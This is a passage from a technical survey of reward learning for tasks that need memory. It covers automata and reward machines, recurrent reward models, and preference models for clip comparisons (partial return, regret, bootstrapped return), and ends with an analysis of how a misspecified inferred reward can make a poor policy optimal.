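$$\Diamond(g_1 \wedge \Diamond(g_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \Diamond g_n)).$$

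For one coffee order, this becomes $\Diamond(\text{order} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{delivery})$. But a robot that brings three cups before anyone orders also satisfies this formula if it serves the order afterwards. A second condition, $\neg\text{delivery}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{order}$, rules this out by requiring that there be no delivery until there is an order. Software can translate such formulas into automata, which engineers can use as reward machines.

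Temporal logic still has the limits of finite automata. Gaon and Brafman note that LDL$_f$, a widely used logic for finite histories, can describe exactly the same sets of histories as regular expressions, and therefore as finite automata. A short formula may also require a large automaton. For example, a deterministic automaton that checks "someone ordered at the tenth-last step" needs 1,024 states, because it has to track whether someone ordered at each of the last ten steps.

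A harder problem arises when a formula has no deadline. Suppose a robot must eventually get through a door and has two levers. Each pull usually does nothing, but with a small probability $p$, the good lever opens the door and the bad one locks it permanently. The robot is certain to succeed eventually if it pulls only the good lever, and certain to fail if it pulls only the bad one. But it can't learn which is which until a pull has an effect, which takes about $1/p$ pulls. Because $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of trials chosen in advance is enough for every such environment, whatever learning algorithm the robot uses.

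A deadline removes the difficulty. If $p$ is one in a million and the robot has 100 steps, even the good lever opens the door only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong lever barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect. An engineer who specifies that a task must "eventually" succeed and wants a guarantee from finite experience therefore has to add a deadline or discounting, and so decide how late a success may come.

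### Learning the automaton from rewarded histories

If nobody writes the automaton, the agent can try to infer it from experience. Gaon and Brafman combined two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with two methods for learning automata. Their agent starts without memory. It explores, stores its histories and notes which of them ended in a reward. The automaton learner then builds an automaton that accepts the rewarded histories and rejects the others. The agent adds the automaton's state to its own, replays the stored histories to get initial values for the new states, and continues exploring. If new histories contradict the automaton, the agent learns another.

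One of the automaton learners, EDSM, merges states. Suppose the robot's records show a reward after "order, deliver" and after "order, wait, deliver", but none after "deliver" or "wait, deliver". EDSM first builds a tree with a separate state for every beginning of a recorded history. It can then merge the states after "order" and "order, wait", which look alike because a delivery earns a reward in both. The merged state has a loop for waiting, so the automaton also covers an order followed by a hundred waits, which the robot has never tried. Merging lets EDSM generalise, but it can also introduce errors, and a bad merge early on affects all later ones.

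The other learner, L*, needs to be told whether a particular history earns a reward and whether its current automaton is correct. Since there is no teacher, the agent checks the first by trying to produce that history and the second by looking for a history that the automaton misclassifies. Gaon and Brafman prove that the versions with L* converge to an optimal policy, provided that a finite automaton can describe the reward, the underlying algorithm converges and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. Their implementation also departs from the proof, because it records a history as unrewarded, perhaps wrongly, if the agent fails to produce it within a set number of attempts.

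A fast general method is unlikely. Gaon and Brafman cite classic results that recovering an exact automaton from arbitrary labelled examples is computationally hard, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn even an approximately correct one in general. Guaranteeing efficient learning requires extra information, such as the answers L* gets from its teacher.

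In the simplest experiments, the agent chose among several slot-machine arms. In one version, it earned a reward only for choosing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. An agent without memory settles on a single arm and earns nothing. With the correct automaton, agents found the best policy within 100,000 steps. L* did much better than EDSM here, because the agent could easily test any sequence of arms.

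The robot world was a five-by-five grid with two stains to clean and two pieces of fruit to pick up, and moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. In one task, picking up fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned both stains. R-max needed about 2 million steps when it had the correct automaton. With EDSM, it reached a good policy after roughly 8 million, while L* and plain R-max made little progress. The randomness made L*'s queries hard to answer, and L* produced large automata that overfitted the map. In another task, fruit earned a reward only immediately after two moves to the right. L* succeeded after about 10 million steps, compared with 6 million for the correct automaton, and EDSM got stuck. When both rewards were available, R-max did not reach the best policy with either learner.

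These are very large numbers of steps for tasks that a person could describe in one sentence. The agent also had more information than a reward learner usually gets. The environment supplied the true reward, without noise, at the exact step where the agent earned it, and the agent could tell different kinds of reward apart even when they had the same value. So the method learns the memory but is given the reward signal. If a human rater supplied that signal instead, a few mistaken labels could change the automaton.

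### Noisy events, random rewards and no rewards at all

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* allows the machine's rewards to be random and infers the machine from the agent's histories. This addresses a problem that Gaon and Brafman left open, which is how to tell whether a reward that varies for no visible reason is random or depends on history.

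Parac, Nodari and colleagues allow for errors in event detection. Their algorithm describes the machine as a logic program and looks for the program that minimizes its own length plus the penalties for recorded histories it fails to explain. The penalty is smaller for histories with uncertain events, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it explains enough reliable evidence. The agent learns a new machine whenever the current one probably misclassifies a new history. In their tests, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. The environment still told the agent whether each history had reached the goal, had reached a dead end or was incomplete.

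*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) goes further and uses neither rewards nor event labels. It starts from the behaviour of an expert who already acts optimally. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different states of the task. In the coffee robot example, an expert at the desk drives to the kitchen after an order and stays put otherwise, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a solver looks for a machine and a labelling of the environment's states that satisfy all the constraints.

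Shehab and colleagues prove that checking histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps is enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For 25 cells and a limit of three machine states, that is 225 steps. Shorter histories may be enough in a particular case, but the bound gives an idea of how far 1.5-second clips fall short of a guaranteed length. The method also assumes that the model of the environment and the expert's exact action probabilities are known. It can only recover a machine that explains the expert's behaviour, and this may not be the machine the designer intended.

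### Recovering hidden state from scores for whole episodes

Early and colleagues replaced the automaton with a recurrent neural network and did not define any events beforehand. They treated the problem as *multiple-instance learning*, in which each label applies to a bag of items and the learner has to work out how the individual items contributed. Here the bag is an episode, the items are its steps, and the label is the episode's return. Unlike in the simplest form of multiple-instance learning, the order of the items matters. The model assumes that

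$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state that carries information forward. It plays the same role as the machine state $u$, except that it consists of continuous numbers and the network learns both what to store and how to update it. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and labelled returns. The most accurate model overall used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and computed each step's reward from both the hidden state and the current step.

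Four of the five tasks were treasure hunts like the earlier one with the key, where the state contained only the agent's position. The fifth was a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard control task, in which the lander had to spend 50 steps on its pad and then take off and hover. The table compares the models' errors in predicting return on episodes not used in training. Lunar Lander uses a different scale from the other tasks.

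| Task | What the reward also depends on | Markov model | LSTM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Moving | where the moving treasure is now | 22.24 | 5.307 |
| Key | whether the agent has collected the key | 7.764 | 0.391 |
| Charger | how long the agent has spent charging | 7.783 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander | how long the lander has been on its pad | 2.297 | 0.501 |

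The Markov model's error is between 4 and 216 times as large. It fails on Timer because the treasure is worth −1 per step in the first half of the episode and +1 in the second, and a model whose only input is the position must assign it the same value in both halves.

A model can predict the return well without giving useful rewards for individual steps. Another LSTM model predicted the return from its final hidden state, and Early and colleagues then computed each step's reward from the change in that prediction. On Timer, its return error was only 3.15, but its error on individual rewards was 101.8, compared with 0.217 for the Markov model.

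Agents trained on the best LSTM model also received its hidden state as input. Their performance came closest to that of agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and exceeded it on Timer and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, they were the only agents trained on a learned reward that reliably learned to hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the policy could use the network's hidden state more easily than the true one. They did not report results for agents trained on the Markov model, so the table compares the models' predictions but not the behaviour of agents trained on them.

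The labels are the main weakness. A programmed oracle gave the exact return of every episode, but hardly anyone could watch an agent for 100 steps and report that the episode was worth 37. The model tolerated errors fairly well. On nearly every measure, it stayed more accurate than the Markov model with clean labels until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped between episodes. But human errors are unlikely to be random swaps, and Early and colleagues left tests with people to future work. They also limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough.

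### Comparisons made by an automaton

People find comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. Alinejad and colleagues studied reward learning from comparisons in tasks with memory, using an automaton in place of the human rater. Their method, RLAF, is given the automaton, so it learns the size of the rewards but not the memory.

For each trajectory, RLAF counts the subgoals completed in the right order, $N_s$, and measures the distance $d$ from the final position to the next subgoal. The score is $w_s N_s - w_d d$, with $w_s$ much larger than $w_d$. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key, open a chest and collect a shield before facing a dragon. If $w_s$ is 10 and $w_d$ is 1, a run that opens the chest and stops four cells from the shield scores 16, while a run that only gets the key and stops one cell from the chest scores 9, so the first run wins the comparison. A reward model then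 learns to give the winner a higher return by some margin. Both the reward model and the policy take the automaton's state as input. In the static version, the reward model learns once from random behaviour. The dynamic version alternates between collecting new comparisons and improving the policy.

Alinejad and colleagues describe these as comparisons of trajectory segments, but the procedure starts the automaton from its initial state each time. This works for runs recorded from the beginning, but a clip that starts just after the agent has picked up the key would get no credit for opening the chest, because the automaton would still be in the state before the key is picked up. A recurrent reward model has the same problem if its hidden state is reset at the start of each clip. One way to avoid this is to store the automaton's state at the start of the clip, but that is possible only once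 the automaton exists.

The RLAF experiments used four grid worlds of between 25 and 64 cells, a car that collects items on hilly terrain, and a warehouse robot. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the grid worlds and was competitive in the others, and both versions beat all the baselines in the car and warehouse tasks. But the experiments don't include a reward model without memory trained on the same comparisons, so they don't show how much the memory contributed. The comparison with ordinary reward machines is also hard to interpret, because reward values can change how quickly an agent learns and the paper gives two different sets of values for that baseline. In one place the reward is 1 for each correct step through the automaton, and elsewhere it is 5 for each subgoal and 10 for finishing.

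In a separate test, Alinejad and colleagues examined whether the comparisons reflect an agent's chances of finishing the task. They scored 200 partial runs using values from an agent they had trained earlier, then let a trained policy continue from each endpoint 50 times. The policy finished the task in 94% of attempts from the higher-scoring half and 73% from the lower-scoring half. So the scores contain information about what happens after the run ends, but that information came from the trained agent, and a person watching a clip may not have it.

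They also prove that RLAF finds a nearly optimal policy if, among other conditions, the learned return is already close to the true return on most trajectories. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this, since they show which trajectory is better but not by how much.

| Method | Who supplies the labels | What a label covers | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaon and Brafman | the environment's true reward | the history up to that step | the automaton |
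| Parac, Nodari and colleagues | the environment's goal and failure signals | the history up to that step | the reward machine |
| Shehab and colleagues | an optimal expert's actions | the history up to that step | the machine and the event labels |
| Early and colleagues | a programmed oracle | a whole episode | the hidden state and the rewards |
| Alinejad and colleagues | a given automaton | two runs from the start | the rewards |

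In all five methods, the policy can read the memory. None of the methods learned the memory from human judgments of short clips, the kind of data most reward learners have.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can often turn a written description of a task into a machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-4o write the machine, the program code that detects its events, and a short instruction for each of its states. A second model reviewed the drafts, and a person could correct them. Agents using these machines learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, a task that requires collecting wood, stone and iron first. Agents rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. Part of the difference comes from the extra rewards for intermediate steps, so it does not measure the benefit of memory alone.

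Parac and Ardon checked the machines written by a language model more systematically. In 114 of 120 attempts across twelve tasks, the model produced a machine that behaved exactly like an expert's. The other six were malformed. When the model also received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. Writing the machine no longer seems to be the difficult part for tasks of this size.

They then trained policies from images with the expert-written machines, using a vision-language model to detect the events. The results therefore show the value of having a machine, but not whether it helps to have a language model write it. For comparison, they trained other policies on rewards from the same vision-language model, which judged either progress on the whole task or its completion. In a task that required visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, the success rate was 100%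 with the machine and 31% and 14% with the other two rewards. For putting a cube in a drawer, it was 87% with the machine and 6% and 2% with the others. In the triangle task, the policies without a machine were recurrent, so they had their own memory, but it did not make up for the poor reward.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The vision-language model estimated progress from shuffled images of an agent that had to reach a triangle and then a circle. The correlation between its estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. When the objects turned yellow after a visit, so that each image showed what had already happened, the correlation rose to 0.88. When Parac and Ardon split the run at the triangle and judged each part separately, the correlation reached 0.99.

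Event detection is now the weak point, because a false detection can put the machine in the wrong state and leave it there. If a detector falsely reports an order in 2% of steps, the chance of at least one false order within 50 steps is 64%, and the coffee robot's machine will then stay in the wrong state until the next delivery. Parac and Ardon saw this effect in a task where a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. The success rate was 97% with perfect event labels but only 16% when the machine treated every label from the vision-language model as correct. Keeping a probability for each machine state and updating it from the predicted labels alone did not help, and the success rate was 13%. It rose to 53% when the update also used knowledge of which events can hold together at each stage of the task. The full method also uses the detector's error rates, and Parac and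 Ardon still needed some trajectories with correct event labels to estimate them.

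## What do judgments of short clips tell a reward learner?

Even if a Markov reward can express the task, perhaps because an engineer has added the missing memory to the state, the learner still has to recover that reward from people's choices between clips. What it recovers depends on how people choose. They might consider only what happens in the clip, or also where the agent seems to be heading. A *preference model* is an assumption about how people choose, expressed as the probability that a person with a particular true reward in mind will choose one clip over another.

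### Three ways to score a clip

The three main preference models all use the Bradley–Terry formula, but they differ in the score they give each clip. For a clip $\sigma$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, the *partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues assumed this score, and most later work has done the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed *regret* instead, which adds up how much expected return each action gives up compared with the best one:

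$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The stars mark values under an optimal policy. Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise, and people who follow this model tend to choose the clip with less of it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, studied a third score, the *bootstrapped return*:

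$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the return that the person expects after the clip ends, whether or not that expectation is correct.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two clips, each two steps long, from a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. The agent moves away from the goal in the first clip and towards it in the second. To add the bootstrapped return, suppose that both clips start five steps from the goal and that the person judges distances correctly. The agent then ends seven steps from the goal in the first clip and three in the second.

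| Score | Away from the goal | Towards the goal | Probability of choosing the second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Bootstrapped return | −9 | −5 | 0.98 |

If people judged clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, they would be indifferent between two clips with equal sums even when one ends in a worse situation, which seems wrong. Partial return can even rank the worse clip higher. Suppose one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return as long as its clip ends before the impact.

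Regret and bootstrapped return agree on this pair because the clips start equally far from the goal. When transitions are not random, regret equals $V^*(s_0)$ minus the bootstrapped return computed with optimal values, so the two can disagree when the clips start in different places. Suppose one agent starts one step from the goal and takes two steps away from it, while another starts 20 steps from the goal and takes two steps toward it. The first agent has the higher bootstrapped return (−5 versus −20), but the second has the lower regret (0 versus 4). Luck can also make the two scores disagree. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high bootstrapped return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

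### Which score do people use?

To compare partial return and regret, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost. Because the researchers had set the reward, they could compute each clip's score under either model. Removing participants who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

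Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. These losses mean that the person's actual answer typically received a probability of about 57% under regret, 54% under partial return and 50% under guessing. Regret's advantage is therefore small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. Part of the error comes from pairs that people rated as equal, on which no model can do better than 0.69.

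A second, more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip in which the agent's position improved more (rank correlations of at least 0.3), so something other than the reward inside the clip affects their choices.

The difference between the models mattered most when there were few choices to learn from. The researchers divided the choices into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With roughly 18 to 90 choices per set, the regret model more often led to a near-optimal policy. With about 180 or more, both models always did. But partial return had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, partial return led to a policy worse than acting at random.

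Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game to test whether people can learn to follow a particular model. Ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret and ten had no training. Both kinds of training moved people's choices towards the model they had been taught. In a follow-up, new participants had the same training but then judged clips from a different game, and only the training in partial return still had an effect. Even so, the untrained group's choices fitted regret better than the partial-return group's choices fitted partial return, so people seem to lean towards regret without training.

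Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

None of these experiments separates good decisions from good outcomes, because the games had no randomness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but the question significantly shifted choices towards regret. With only ten people per group, this is weak evidence about whether people naturally judge by outcomes or regret.

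### What unlimited labels would reveal

Even if a preference model describes people's choices well, the labels it produces may not be enough to determine the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited choices generated by the model, covering every pair of clips, are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

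Ranking clips by regret passes this test because the clips with the least regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions. The top-ranked clips therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and any reward that reproduces the choices must make those same actions optimal.

One way partial return can fail involves risk. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If people always choose the clip with the higher partial return, they prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if a win is worth 11. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make more of them when two partial returns are close, so the error rate shows how large the difference is.

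A second failure occurs in tasks that can end early. Choices between equally long clips do not reveal a constant added to every step's reward. But in the grid world, adding 2 per step would change the reward from −1 to +1 and give the agent a reason to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who had learned to calculate partial return followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to relatively poor policies. The researchers attribute the poor policies to that model's lack of identifiability. Training raters to follow the assumed model is therefore not enough if the model's labels omit information the learner needs.

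### Mistaking advantage for reward

To explain why systems that assume partial return work so well if people judge by regret, Knox and colleagues start by observing that both models have the same form. Each adds up some function $g(s,a)$ over the steps of a clip and compares the totals. The training procedure fits $g$ the same way whatever it represents. The fitted $g$ approximates the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage $A^*$ if they judge by regret. In the second case, the engineer then gives the agent the approximate advantage as a reward.

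With the exact advantage, this mistake does not change which policies are optimal. To see why, take a task with a discount factor below 1, and let $V'$ and $Q'$ be the optimal values when $A^*$ serves as the reward. The optimal advantage is never positive, so no policy can have a return above 0. In every state, at least one action has an advantage of exactly 0, so an agent that always chooses such actions has a return of 0. Hence $V'(s) = 0$ in every state, and

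$$Q'(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'(s')] = A^*(s,a).$$

The same actions are therefore optimal under the mistaken reward and the true reward, namely those with $A^*(s,a) = 0$.

The discount factor has no effect because it multiplies zero. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore does as well as one that plans far into the future, since the person who judged the clips has already done the planning. In the five-cell corridor from the first section, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ could not tell which way to go. With the advantages as rewards, it would get 0 for stepping down and −0.171 for stepping up, so it would choose correctly at once.

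Using $A^*$ as the reward also makes learning faster. It is a case of *potential-based shaping*, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, here $V^*$, to the original reward and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

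The drawback is that an advantage describes good decisions in one particular environment. If roadworks block a delivery route, the old advantages still penalise the detour, even though the true reward favours reaching the destination.

### How small errors create loops

In practice, a learner can only estimate the advantage, and its highest estimate in a state may not be exactly 0. Adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change how equally long clips compare, so the estimates may all be too high or too low.

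In the grid world where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A step away and back therefore totals −2, which makes any detour worse than going straight to the goal. But if every estimated advantage is too high by 1.5, the same round trip earns 1. An agent that doesn't discount can repeat it forever and collect unlimited reward, while going straight to the goal from five steps away earns only 7.5 before the episode ends. The estimates still rank the actions correctly in every state, but the policy that maximises total reward never reaches the goal.

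Whether an undiscounted agent tries to end an episode depends on the total learned reward around each *loop*, a path that returns to the state where it began. The agent avoids ending the episode if any loop has a positive total, and tries to end it if every loop has a negative total. Trying to end the episode is just as bad when the task is to keep patrolling a building.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated people who judged by regret. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards and planned ahead with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the second agent's choices. The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the better agent was the one predicted from the largest loop total and whether the best policy for the true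 task ends the episode.

The mistake was usually harmless in these worlds, and loops account for nearly all the exceptions. But nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the largest loop total, so an engineer cannot assume it will be favourable.

A partial fix is to let clips continue after the episode ends, with the agent staying in its final state and receiving 0 at every step. Comparisons between finished and unfinished runs then help determine the constant, because adding it to the other steps now changes some predictions. In a test on 30 grid worlds, this brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Simply taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem entirely, but only if the scores are advantages.

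### Judging one reply at a time

Another gap in partial return is that labels for one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor, though labels for longer clips contain some. The first reward in a clip has weight $\gamma^0 = 1$, so the score of a one-step clip is just $r(s_0,a_0)$ whatever the discount factor. Two people who agree about the reward but differ in how much they care about the future would label these clips identically, even if different policies were best for them.

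Chatbot training is the main example, because it usually treats each reply as a one-step episode. Ignoring later turns in this way amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a conversation continues and rewards are supposed to accumulate over it. (How the model produces the words within a reply is a separate matter.)

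If raters judge by regret, however, the same procedure makes sense. The score is then an advantage, which already includes the reply's later effects, and the discount factor does not affect which reply is best. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the regret interpretation requires raters to know how the conversation would continue under the best possible replies. This is a strong assumption, since raters are comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

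Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to the steps of a chatbot's reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution judges it by how it will probably turn out and by what the writer could have done instead. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematics benchmarks and human preference datasets. These results fit their account of human judgment but don't test it directly, since a training method can work better for other reasons.

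### When people are wrong about the future

A learner that assumes people judge clips by regret can mistake a person's false belief for a goal. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, close to the treasure. This person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. If the learner has the correct map, it can explain that preference only by inferring that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

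A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, $r$ for the reward and $V$ for the person's expectations. It can assign a high expected value to the left edge without assigning it a high reward. After fitting both, it discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and the correct map. The learner can separate the two functions because $V$ affects a clip's score only through the final state. When two clips end in the same state, their $V$ terms cancel, and the choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

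Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, a Markov reward must be able to express the person's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. This excludes the coffee robot unless the state records the order. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They must imagine the same policy and environment for every clip. The starting point there must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. The imagined world need not match the real one, but it can't include a mistake that permanently changes those frequencies.

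If both conditions hold, some pair of functions $(r,V)$ explains all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, $r$ represents the person's true goals. To recover $r$ from choices, a learner also needs enough data on every pair of clips, and the person must choose the clip they prefer more than half the time.

Learning from these judgments can take a lot of data. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, one simulated person understood the walls and another believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but when the clips never ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, and the benefit grew with the size of the person's expectations relative to the rewards. This suggests pairing clips that end in the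 same state, although matching the final states of two robot videos is much harder than matching two cells on a grid.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited choices would reveal the person's goals if the learner knew how the environment works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
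|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| Regret | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here, since it includes partial return as the case where $V$ is always 0. Assuming regret can produce bad behavior even when people have no false beliefs. Suppose staying in a good state carries a tiny penalty, while moving to a bad state carries no penalty at first but a large one at every later step. People who judge one-step clips by partial return prefer the move. A learner that treats this preference as a difference in advantage ranks moving as the best decision, and the agent ends up in the bad state.

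The first column is consistent with the proof that an advantage can safely serve as a reward, because regret and bootstrapped return differ in whether they include the value of the starting state. Regret includes it, so the values cancel from one step to the next and leave only harmless shaping. Bootstrapped return omits it, so a learner that assumes partial return may treat the value of the final state as reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines this danger further.

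The work above concerns simulated or idealised people, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether expectations affect real choices in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. One group watched a self-driving car handle traffic well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives along the same route, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

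The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants were also told that their choices would help improve the car, which may have encouraged them to think ahead. Still, partial return does not easily explain the result, because everyone judged the same clips. The result is also evidence against the assumption that people always imagine an optimal driver. Dandekar and colleagues propose replacing $A^*$ with the advantage under the policy the rater expects the agent to follow.

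*SP3O* makes a similar assumption for a practical training algorithm, on the grounds that people may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. It assumes that a rater scores a clip by its discounted reward plus a noisy guess at what the current policy will achieve afterwards. The guess has weight $\gamma^{L-1}$ for a clip of $L$ steps, which is 0.79 when $L = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting therefore reduces the guess's influence by only about a fifth for clips as short as those in the Atari experiments.

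The accuracy of raters' expectations about an agent affects how well it performs, as well as how the learner interprets their labels. Dandekar and colleagues simulated agents that sometimes moved at random in a grid world with cliffs. When half the moves were random, labels from raters who expected perfect control taught the agent to walk too close to the edge. Its average return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 when raters knew about the random moves. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, expecting perfect control gave the better average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they compare clips, and warn that choosing a flattering sample would manipulate the labels.

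## When does the best policy for an inferred reward fail the real task?

When a learner wrongly treats raters' expectations as reward, the agent earns reward for reaching a promising position, whether or not it goes on to finish the task. Rewarding progress this way is harmless or even useful in some tasks, but in others a small amount of this reward makes the worst possible policy optimal.

### A means, an end and a long wait

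*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, contains an example with three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *means* has a reward of −1, and the *end* has a large reward, $M$. In the common state and at the means, the agent can either stay or try to move on. An attempt to move from the common state to the means succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving on from the means always leads to the end, and the end always leads back to the common state. Rewards are not discounted, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step over an endless run.

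With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps per cycle in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It collects a reward of 19 per 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that goes to the means and stays there forever averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

Now suppose that the inferred reward is correct for the common state and the end, but gives the means a reward of $x$. Staying at the means then earns $x$ per step, while going round earns $x + 20$ every 17 steps. Staying is the better policy if

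$$x > \frac{x+20}{17}, \qquad \text{that is, if } x > 1.25.$$

For other values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, a round trip takes $2 + 1/\epsilon$ steps, and the same calculation gives

$$x > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the threshold falls to about 0.2, because the agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the end, while nothing limits its time at the means. The true reward at the means is −1 and the threshold is always above 0, so an error of less than 1 is harmless here. But an error slightly above 1 is easy to overlook when the end is worth 20 or 1,000.

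### Three meanings of "locally optimal"

People may call a failing policy "locally optimal" for three different reasons, and the same three states can produce all of them.

A greedy agent considers only the next reward. Even with the correct reward function, it never leaves the common state, because the means reduces its reward by 1. A longer planning horizon solves this problem.

A policy search can also get stuck. Suppose the agent counts all future rewards but improves its policy only by small adjustments. Its initial policy never leaves the common state and, at the means, would move on only once in 30 steps on average. A visit to the means would therefore lose 30 in reward on average, more than the 20 gained at the end. Leaving the common state slightly more often lowers the agent's average, so the search stops at an average of 0. Another policy scores higher under the same reward, and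 wider exploration or a demonstration could help the agent find it.

In the remaining case, the policy is fully optimal for the wrong reward. If the means has an inferred reward of 2, an agent that plans perfectly and searches every policy will go to the means and stay there. Better planning and search only make it do this more reliably. One can recognise this failure by scoring a good run under the inferred reward, as with the coffee robot. Going round averages 22/17, or about 1.29, and staying averages 2, so the agent is maximising the inferred reward. In the other two cases, the good run would score higher than the agent's behaviour.

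### How value becomes reward

The means has a negative reward but a high value. In a task without discounting, the value of a state measures how much more the agent collects by starting there than by starting somewhere else, if it follows the best policy. If the common state has a value of 0, and again $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the means has a value of 16.8, because starting there saves an average wait of 15 steps, and a step is worth 1.12 on average. This is nearly as much as the value of the end, which is 18.9.

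*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the word *conflation* for an inferred reward that mixes the two. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, such a reward has the form

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

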